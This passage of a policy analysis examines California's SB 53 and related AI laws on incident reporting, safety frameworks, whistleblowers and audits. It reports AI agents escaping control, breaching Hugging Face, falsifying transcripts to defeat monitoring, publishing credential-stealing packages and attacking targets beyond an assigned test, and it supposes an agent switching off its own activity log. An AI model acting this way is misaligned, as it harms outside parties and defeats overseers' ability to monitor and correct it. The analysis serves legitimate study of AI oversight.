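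Hugging Face detected the activity on its own systems and stopped it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI has since called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). A reporting law should cover such incidents, but Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold.

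The breach was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but nobody reported a death or an injury, so the definition's loss-of-control category did not apply. The model-weights category has the same requirement, so it would not have applied even if the agents had taken weights. Unsupervised cyberattacks are listed under catastrophic risk, but no reported harm came close to the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in property loss. LawAI says that three of the four categories require physical harm to have occurred already. That is slightly too strong, because a billion-dollar property loss would also qualify under catastrophic risk, but it describes this case well enough.

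The deception category is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury. Falsified transcripts look very much like an attempt to defeat monitoring, and OpenAI was testing its models for hacking, not deceit. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A reasonable engineer could have said yes. LawAI objects that no developer can make that judgement with confidence. Such uncertain wording gives a company that prefers not to report a respectable argument for staying silent. Wei and Heim recount that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had a similar experience with car makers. Its requirements for handing over documents about safety defects were unclear, and manufacturers denied that the faults were safety-related, though one later recalled its cars for those same faults.

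The gap in California's law matters even though OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and to the European Commission's AI Office, because a company that chooses what to disclose can also choose what to leave out. OpenAI did not report to the AI Office that in May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials.

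California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more episodes than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. If the state's number is right and none of those episodes hurt anyone, SB 53's loss-of-control category covered none of them. The state got the figure through an investigation that the attorney general's office announced only in September, after the most conspicuous episode was already public.

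### The proposed amendments

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend a definition that would include events like the breach. LawAI responded with a list of amendments, beginning with the definition itself. It would have developers report four kinds of event whether or not any harm followed:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or removal;
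- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

An engineer can observe all of these, so the duty to report would apply without anyone first having to decide whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since otherwise a company could avoid reporting them by not looking. This is a real concern. NPR reports that after the breach, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

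LawAI's amendment would also make the reporting duty depend on the developer rather than the model. SB 53 covers only incidents involving a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it is not publicly known whether the internal model behind the breach met that threshold. More efficient training will probably produce models below the threshold that are more capable than today's best. Under the amendment, a company that qualifies as a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. The Office of Emergency Services could also add new kinds of incident by regulation.

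Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they consider material to public safety, public health or national security. The office would gain power to compel records and testimony, direct a company to investigate particular questions, examine its systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. Officials could also send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same weakness. SB 53 doesn't provide for such alerts, so sharing lessons from incidents currently depends mostly on a yearly summary.

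### Cost, volume and candour

The most familiar objection is cost. When SB 53 became law in 2025, the Chamber of Progress warned that it could discourage startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that the law's approach could slow innovation and entrench the largest companies, according to Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. Neither point has much force against these amendments, because they would add reportable events at companies that train frontier models without extending the rules to companies that don't. A company that can pay for 10^26 operations can pay to file reports, although keeping five years of evidence and answering investigators would cost more.

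Over-reporting is a better objection. Testers routinely try to make models circumvent controls, and LawAI's list, read literally, might make every success reportable. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can overwhelm officials with reports of doubtful use. If the upper estimate from medicine held for AI, there would be 300 near misses for every event that hurt somebody. The legislature could deal with much of this by exempting behaviour that a test was designed to provoke and that stayed inside the test, much as SB 53 already does for deception. It could also let developers report minor events in batches. LawAI's catch-all category also limits the volume by letting developers decide what is material, but this restores some of the discretion that the rest of the list is meant to remove.

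The most serious objection is that companies will become less candid. California's complaint against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures, and lawyers at every other developer will have noticed that. Engineers have a reason to write down less if their records may end up in a lawsuit. An office that could compel testimony and publish findings would also look much more like a regulator than like NASA. Requiring companies to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents helps a little, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company honestly missed an incident or chose not to look.

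This objection applies mainly to near misses. When agents break into another company, the victim may well find out, as Hugging Face did, so the developer gains little by keeping quiet. But only the developer knows about a near miss inside its own laboratory, so its willingness to report matters a great deal. Wei and Heim found agreement among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. LawAI itself suggests that the EU might give those who report a "safe harbour" from sanctions, as aviation does, but its list for California contains nothing similar. Adding one seems sensible, though it would have to be narrow, because ethics advocates will reasonably refuse a rule that lets a company escape responsibility for real victims by filing a report first. One solution would be to keep the report itself out of court but let people prove the same facts with other evidence.

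### What the definition gave away

SB 53's supporters won incident reporting in California in 2025. The law included a duty to report, an office to receive the reports, two deadlines and a channel for the public. A California Assembly committee strengthened it during the negotiations, adding the 24-hour rule in July. But the law mostly lacked a duty to report problems before they hurt anyone, which catastrophic-risk advocates needed.

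It isn't clear who took that part out, or whether anyone meant to. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The Chamber of Progress had complained that evasion of human control was too abstract to regulate, and requiring an injury is one way to make it concrete. But a drafter might have added that requirement without any lobbying, since other industries also tend to reserve mandatory reporting for deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm. A California Legislature analysis described the bill as covering incidents "that have materialized", as if that were what "incident" naturally meant.

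The loss did not fall equally on all supporters. A company must report a model that escapes its control and injures one person, which partly serves people who worry about present harm, but it can argue that it owes no report if a thousand agents escape and injure no one. A single figure for dilution would hide this difference, because dilution is close to zero for loss-of-control events that cause injury and close to total for those that cause none. Events without injury are probably far more common, and they are the ones that give warning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A definition that leaves out most near misses defeats much of that purpose.

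A narrow definition of "incident" can weaken a reporting law, and this is hard to notice because nobody has to vote against the measure. People argue over whether the reporting deadline should be 15 days or 72 hours, but the deadline applies only to events that meet the definition. Advocates could guard against this by checking which of a dozen recent near misses a bill's definition would cover. They would need to include several kinds of events, or the definition will fit only the last accident.

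In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, but the proposal's weakness is that it would not cover a foreign government's theft of model weights, or a model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's computers. The governor's panel went further in November, recommending wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, but the legislature still has to define which incidents must be reported.

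## Published safety reports and whistleblower protection

A company can hide a near miss by leaving it out of its published safety report. AI firms often disclosed the agent breakouts of 2026 weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Unless a company has let in an outside auditor, only its own staff can tell whether its report is true, and they may lose their jobs if they speak. Laws that require safety reports therefore depend heavily on laws that protect whistleblowers.

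### What SB 53 makes a company publish

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains frontier models and, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The committee amendments of July 2025 had set the figure at $100 million. Under the enacted text in AGORA, such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The company chooses the thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses one.

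It must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. Smaller frontier developers have to give only routine facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in the "system card" or "model card" that companies already publish with a new model. The California Chamber of Commerce had asked for much the same concession.

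Companies may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

A company's duty to publish a report on a model begins when it makes the model available to others. OpenAI had not intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so it did not have to publish a report on it. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public-records law does not apply to these summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the July 2025 version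 of the bill, which would have made companies publish the assessments on their websites. The loss of that requirement was important for catastrophic-risk advocates, because a company that automates its own research will do so with models that nobody outside the company has seen.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A false statement doesn't count if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

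The four constituencies use these documents differently. Catastrophic-risk advocates look for thresholds and promised responses, so they can tell when a company has exceeded its own limits. People in national security want to know how well a company guards its weights and whether its models help with weapons, but companies are most likely to redact these details. Businesses that build products on a model can judge the risks they are taking on, while the model's developer gets to write the standard it will have to meet. Rights advocates learn the least from the documents, since those required by SB 53 cover catastrophic risk and needn't mention bias or privacy. But a published promise helps anyone who wants to accuse a company of deceiving the public.

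### What the frameworks contain

Many companies had published safety frameworks before any law required it, mostly because of promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them and reduces them, and who is in charge. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept. A framework scored 0 on a criterion it ignored and 100 per cent on one it met in full, and a firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

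The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap with methods already in use.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for commitments to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Safeguards against loss of control had a median score of 6 per cent, the lowest for any part of risk reduction, and consisted mostly of research plans. Seven companies didn't mention internal auditors, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

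These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious, so Anthropic's 34 per cent does not mean that it was about a third as safe as it should have been. Small differences in rank mean little. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind, but two other ratings based on a wider range of evidence put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as the study discloses. But vagueness is a defect in the text itself, and SB 53 enforces that text. A court can't easily decide whether a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

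### A promise the company can rewrite

SB 53 penalises a company for not following its framework but lets it change the framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or the justification. On a literal reading, a company could adopt a weaker rule, release a model under it and publish the rule a few weeks later. A company also has a reason to promise little in the first place, since it can avoid the penalty for breaking a commitment by never making it.

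Companies were weakening their frameworks before the law took effect in January 2026. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found that the final version, released in August, did not. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had hacking abilities that exceeded those thresholds, and the final version omitted them. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research speeding up substantially, for instance to twice its 2020–2024 pace. The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified the changes.

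Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test of the law, because the company explained its reasons at length. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic worried that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the danger might hardly fall and it would lose its influence over what happened next. The previous version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the similar ground that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

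This argument is reasonable for a company that would otherwise be pausing alone, but much weaker as an industry standard, because if every developer makes its promise depend on the others, none of them is bound by it. The new condition releases Anthropic from pausing in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The argument also assumes that a developer adds little danger of its own, which is harder to believe after a year in which models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations.

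SB 53 would have made little difference. If the pledge had been part of Anthropic's framework under the law, the company would have had to publish the revision and its reasons, and it did both. The pledge may not have been in that framework. In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", and its name and timing suggest it was meant to satisfy the law. A company can keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only less ambitious ones in the framework that the attorney general can enforce.

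Forbidding companies to weaken their frameworks would be a mistake, because some early thresholds were probably badly chosen and companies would respond by promising less. A modest improvement would be to require notice before a weaker rule takes effect and to hold any model already in training to the old rule. Officials and employees would then have time to object.

### Two accusations against OpenAI

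The first prominent accusation that a company had broken its framework came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that this model lacked that ability,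 but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, replied that he did not find the documents ambiguous. Whoever was right, OpenAI had interpreted its own promise in the document that accompanied the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the public could not get an answer from a court either.

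California acted much more forcefully after the Hugging Face breach. At the end of September, it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In the same announcement, the department asked anyone who knew about similar incidents to come forward.

In November the California Department of Justice sued OpenAI. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies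 of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers practices that violate other statutes, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. The older laws allow remedies beyond SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies available.

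If the allegations about the subpoenas are true, they show why the state needs insiders. An employee who knows which internal policy the company ignored, or which test it left out of a report, can tell investigators what to ask for.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

Rights advocates have promoted whistleblower protection at least as energetically as catastrophic-risk advocates. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argue in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that companies can silence staff with non-disclosure agreements or threats to take back their shares. They cite a 2007 report that found whistleblowers had detected 43 per cent of fraud in private corporations, while professional auditors had detected 19 per cent. This is encouraging, but fraud is probably easier to recognise than a dangerous model.

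Most companies' own policies did little to encourage staff to speak up. In the SaferAI study, eight of twelve frameworks scored 10 per cent or less on this measure, although Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must report either a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the violation or danger exists, but does not have to be right. The section protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to a newspaper.

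A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An employee who faces retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten other staff. An employee who wins can also recover lawyers' fees.

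The enacted law protects fewer people than the July 2025 version, which covered employees in general and also contractors who worked on catastrophic risk. But it slightly widens what protected workers can report, because it lowers the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

SB 53's new whistleblower section does little for rights advocates, as an example from Cortese and colleagues shows. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer told the Federal Trade Commission and the company's board that an image generator was producing violent content alongside pictures of children. The section would almost certainly not protect an engineer who made the same report, because nothing in the complaint suggests 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

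Members of both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate and the House of Representatives in 2025. That August, Cortese and colleagues thought Congress was unlikely to act quickly, given the Trump administration's preference for deregulation. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of casualties. Someone whose employer retaliated could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and back pay.

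The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which the AI Act extends to violations of the act from August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It allows them to go directly to the authorities, and to the public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to show that it had another reason. But the directive is designed for reports of breaches of EU law, so it does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

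### A worrying result that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer in California tests a new agent 200 times. In three runs, the agent turns off its activity log and then finishes its task normally, and nobody is hurt. The company made no promise about this behaviour in its framework, and it will truthfully state in its transparency report that it tested for evasion and judged the risk acceptable. The engineer's manager wants to release the model in two weeks, but the engineer thinks this is reckless and wants to tell the attorney general.

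| Rule | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Does it protect this engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A violation of a law or regulation | No |
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53's rules | Only in a safety role, and only if the danger could reasonably seem catastrophic |
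| Federal bill, as introduced | Employees and contractors | A violation, a security lapse, or a neglected substantial danger | Probably, if the danger is specific enough |
| EU rules | Workers of most kinds | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Only if the company's response to the result breaches the act (for an engineer in the EU) |

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the general whistleblower law, does not protect an engineer who reports a danger when the company has broken no rule. SB 53 improves on this by protecting some warnings about dangers that are legal. But it does not cover an engineer who works on the product rather than on safety, however alarming the result. Agents now do a great deal of work throughout these companies, so the first person to notice something wrong may well be outside the safety team.

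A safety engineer is in a better position but still has to connect three missing records to a catastrophe. The definition includes evading a developer's control, so the behaviour fits, but its scale is a problem. The engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a material risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident, and that the company's activities therefore pose a specific and substantial danger. Somebody who had studied the Hugging Face breach could make that case, but a court would judge it only after the company had retaliated, so a cautious person might decide not to report. To use the company's anonymous internal channel, the engineer needs only a good-faith belief, but that belief still has to concern a catastrophic danger or a violation.

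Suppose the company had promised in its framework not to release a model that disabled its own monitoring until the company had found the cause. The release would then violate the framework and therefore SB 53. The safety engineer could report the violation without having to predict any casualties. The product engineer could report it too, because SB 53 preserves the right of other employees to report violations under the general law.

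Employees' protection therefore depends partly on what their employer has promised, and the employer can reduce it by rewriting the framework. While a company has a binding pledge to pause, an employee who sees training continue without the promised safeguards can report a clear violation. If the company removes the pledge, the employee has to argue that the training could lead to catastrophe. This matters most for loss of control, because the SaferAI study found the weakest commitments there, leaving staff with the fewest specific promises to cite.

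Legislators could fix much of this by protecting any worker, including a contractor, who tells the attorney general or a superior about what they reasonably believe to be a serious danger to the public. Companies would object that staff disagree about nearly every test, and many of these reports would indeed turn out to be mistaken. Their concern about trade secrets is weaker, because the worker would be speaking only to the government or the company itself. Rights advocates would also have a much better reason to defend the law, since an engineer worried about a product that endangers children would no longer need to predict a catastrophe to be protected.

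## Model evaluations and outside audits

Companies still decide most of what they test and how, but people in all four constituencies want outsiders to have some part in it. Rules about testing cover both model evaluations and audits. A model evaluation measures what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. An audit checks whether a company has done what a law or its own policy requires, which may not involve running a model.

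### From a risk to a decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals break into company networks. Its staff first choose a measurable question, such as whether the model can take over a network without human help. They then build test tasks, perhaps 50 simulated networks with known weaknesses, and try to draw out the model's best performance, a step evaluators call elicitation. They compare the score with a threshold chosen in advance, such as success on half the networks, and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop work on it.

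Poor elicitation is probably the easiest way to get a falsely reassuring result. If a model breaks into a particular network on 20 per cent of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but a criminal who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89 per cent chance of getting in. Safeguards can mislead testers too, because a model's refusal of a dangerous request is poor evidence of what a thief could do with the model. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone who holds a model's weights could undo the training that makes it refuse.

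METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, has compared the major developers' safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what they share, including tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, and conditions under which a company would halt a model's release or even its development. Without such conditions, a company can measure a dangerous ability accurately and still go on to develop and release the model as planned.

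METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model before release is not an adequate way to manage its risks, because the model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The Hugging Face breach, carried out mainly by an unreleased model, supports that view.

Testing how a model tends to behave is harder than testing what it can do, because one success proves an ability. Suppose a model deceives its monitors once in every 1,000 runs. A test of 200 runs would have only about an 18 per cent chance of detecting this, but the model would deceive its monitors about 1,000 times in a million runs. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

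### Four kinds of test

Rights advocates mostly want audits for bias and consumer harm. The best-known example is still ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the program predicted a 77 per cent higher likelihood of reoffending for Black people than for white people, even after controlling for earlier crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. In 2026, two California bills proposed yearly independent audits of companion chatbots, which are closer to what children's advocates now ask for.

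Businesses want product assurance, meaning evidence that a model does its job reliably enough to buy or sell, but the tests may be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Of the 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, so a buyer could not tell whether a score was too low or too high.

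People in national security want tests of whether a model can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That result could be alarming or reassuring, depending on whether Anthropic set the threshold in the right place.

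Catastrophic-risk advocates also want tests for deception and loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported one in September 2026. It gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated hacking assignment, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside the assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the same kind of test, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These figures don't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, but the more than fourfold increase is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that more capable models will be easier to control.

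A bill that requires "evaluation" without specifying which risks could win support from all four groups but produce tests that only one of them wanted. Illinois avoids this by tying its law to catastrophic risk. California's SB 813 refers only to "the risks posed by an AI system or model", so a verifier could specialise in hiring bias and never test for loss of control. Participation is voluntary, so paying customers will largely decide which tests get done. According to CalMatters, the governor's expert panel, whose recommendations dealt only with catastrophic risk, argued that auditors credentialed for that purpose would also make other harms easier to evaluate. That is partly right, since rules on access and conflicts of interest carry over from one kind of audit to another, but the tests mostly don't.

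### Who hires the auditor and who reads the report

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely copies SB 53 and adds a yearly audit, starting in January 2028, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models but doesn't need a state licence.

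The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, how it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The audit mainly checks compliance with the company's own safety framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The act does not require the auditor to test a model.

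Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Officials may ask for access to the report, but again with redactions. The act also exempts any unredacted audit reports officials hold from public-records requests, though it doesn't specify how they would get one. Failing to have an audit can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

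An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That bill and others on healthcare AI and companion chatbots all lost their audit requirements. Trade associations argued that AI auditors had no common standards, credentials or professional discipline, and the committee concluded that this was the main obstacle to requiring audits. The objection was reasonable, but it also let companies oppose audits without opposing oversight.

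The two laws Newsom signed in September 2026 answer the objection without requiring an audit. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations can charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Each must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, but according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the report has to cover only its methods, changes in its funding or governance, and updates to its application, not its findings. Companies have a reason to volunteer for an audit, because a court hearing a claim that their AI caused harm may treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

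From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" audit, broadly one that examines a company's controls for complying with state law, to join a public registry. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor. The audit report goes to the audited company. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the version summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. The bill also has a general rule against conflicts of interest, which will matter more if the agency interprets it strictly.

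SB 813 was cut back more than AB 1405. The July version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, both a legal minimum and a more demanding level. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not understand every industry that uses AI. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the standards. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 37 to 0. The bill gained support as it came to require less, though the votes don't prove that dropping the commission won over the opponents.

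Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved up their main deadlines. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 instead of January 2028, and to set up the registry by December 2027 instead of January 2029. It also asked for advice on requiring every large frontier developer to have verifiers on site.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something similar. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Because the pledges are voluntary, each company can choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms.

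| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | What access it gets | Who sees unredacted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Materials needed to check compliance, including unredacted documents | The developer and the auditor; the state gets a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Whatever the two agree | The company; the state gets no findings automatically |
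| Embedded evaluators | The company | Presence inside the company, on terms it accepts | Whoever the agreement allows |

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation, which the committee quotes at length, is the best guide to what Anthropic might accept. An evaluator would get the company's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. It would have to keep trade secrets and security details confidential but could otherwise publish nearly anything, including complaints about how the company had treated it. These terms are much better than those in Illinois, where the company redacts the auditor's opinion before the public sees it.

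The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that two members of Congress released that month, would require large developers to hire licensed verifiers twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer cases to the attorney general. It is the only arrangement compared here that would routinely give the findings to a government body with a duty to review them.

### Auditors who want to be invited back

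METR has done more outside evaluation of AI models than almost anyone. In October 2026 one of its employees, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. The claim is more believable because METR depends on the companies' cooperation, so Saurous had little to gain by admitting this.

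METR also accepts help from companies it investigates. Its inquiry into OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The inquiry used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. The money is a minor worry, since METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. METR's dependence on companies for access is more serious, because donors cannot grant permission to examine an unreleased model, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next request.

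Outside evaluators have gained some freedom. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not amount to an audit. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. In 2026 it published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and announced that its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, finding several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with an employee of Redwood Research, found more. Soft pressure evidently hasn't stopped METR from publishing unwelcome results, though outsiders can't tell whether it has led METR to tone any of them down.

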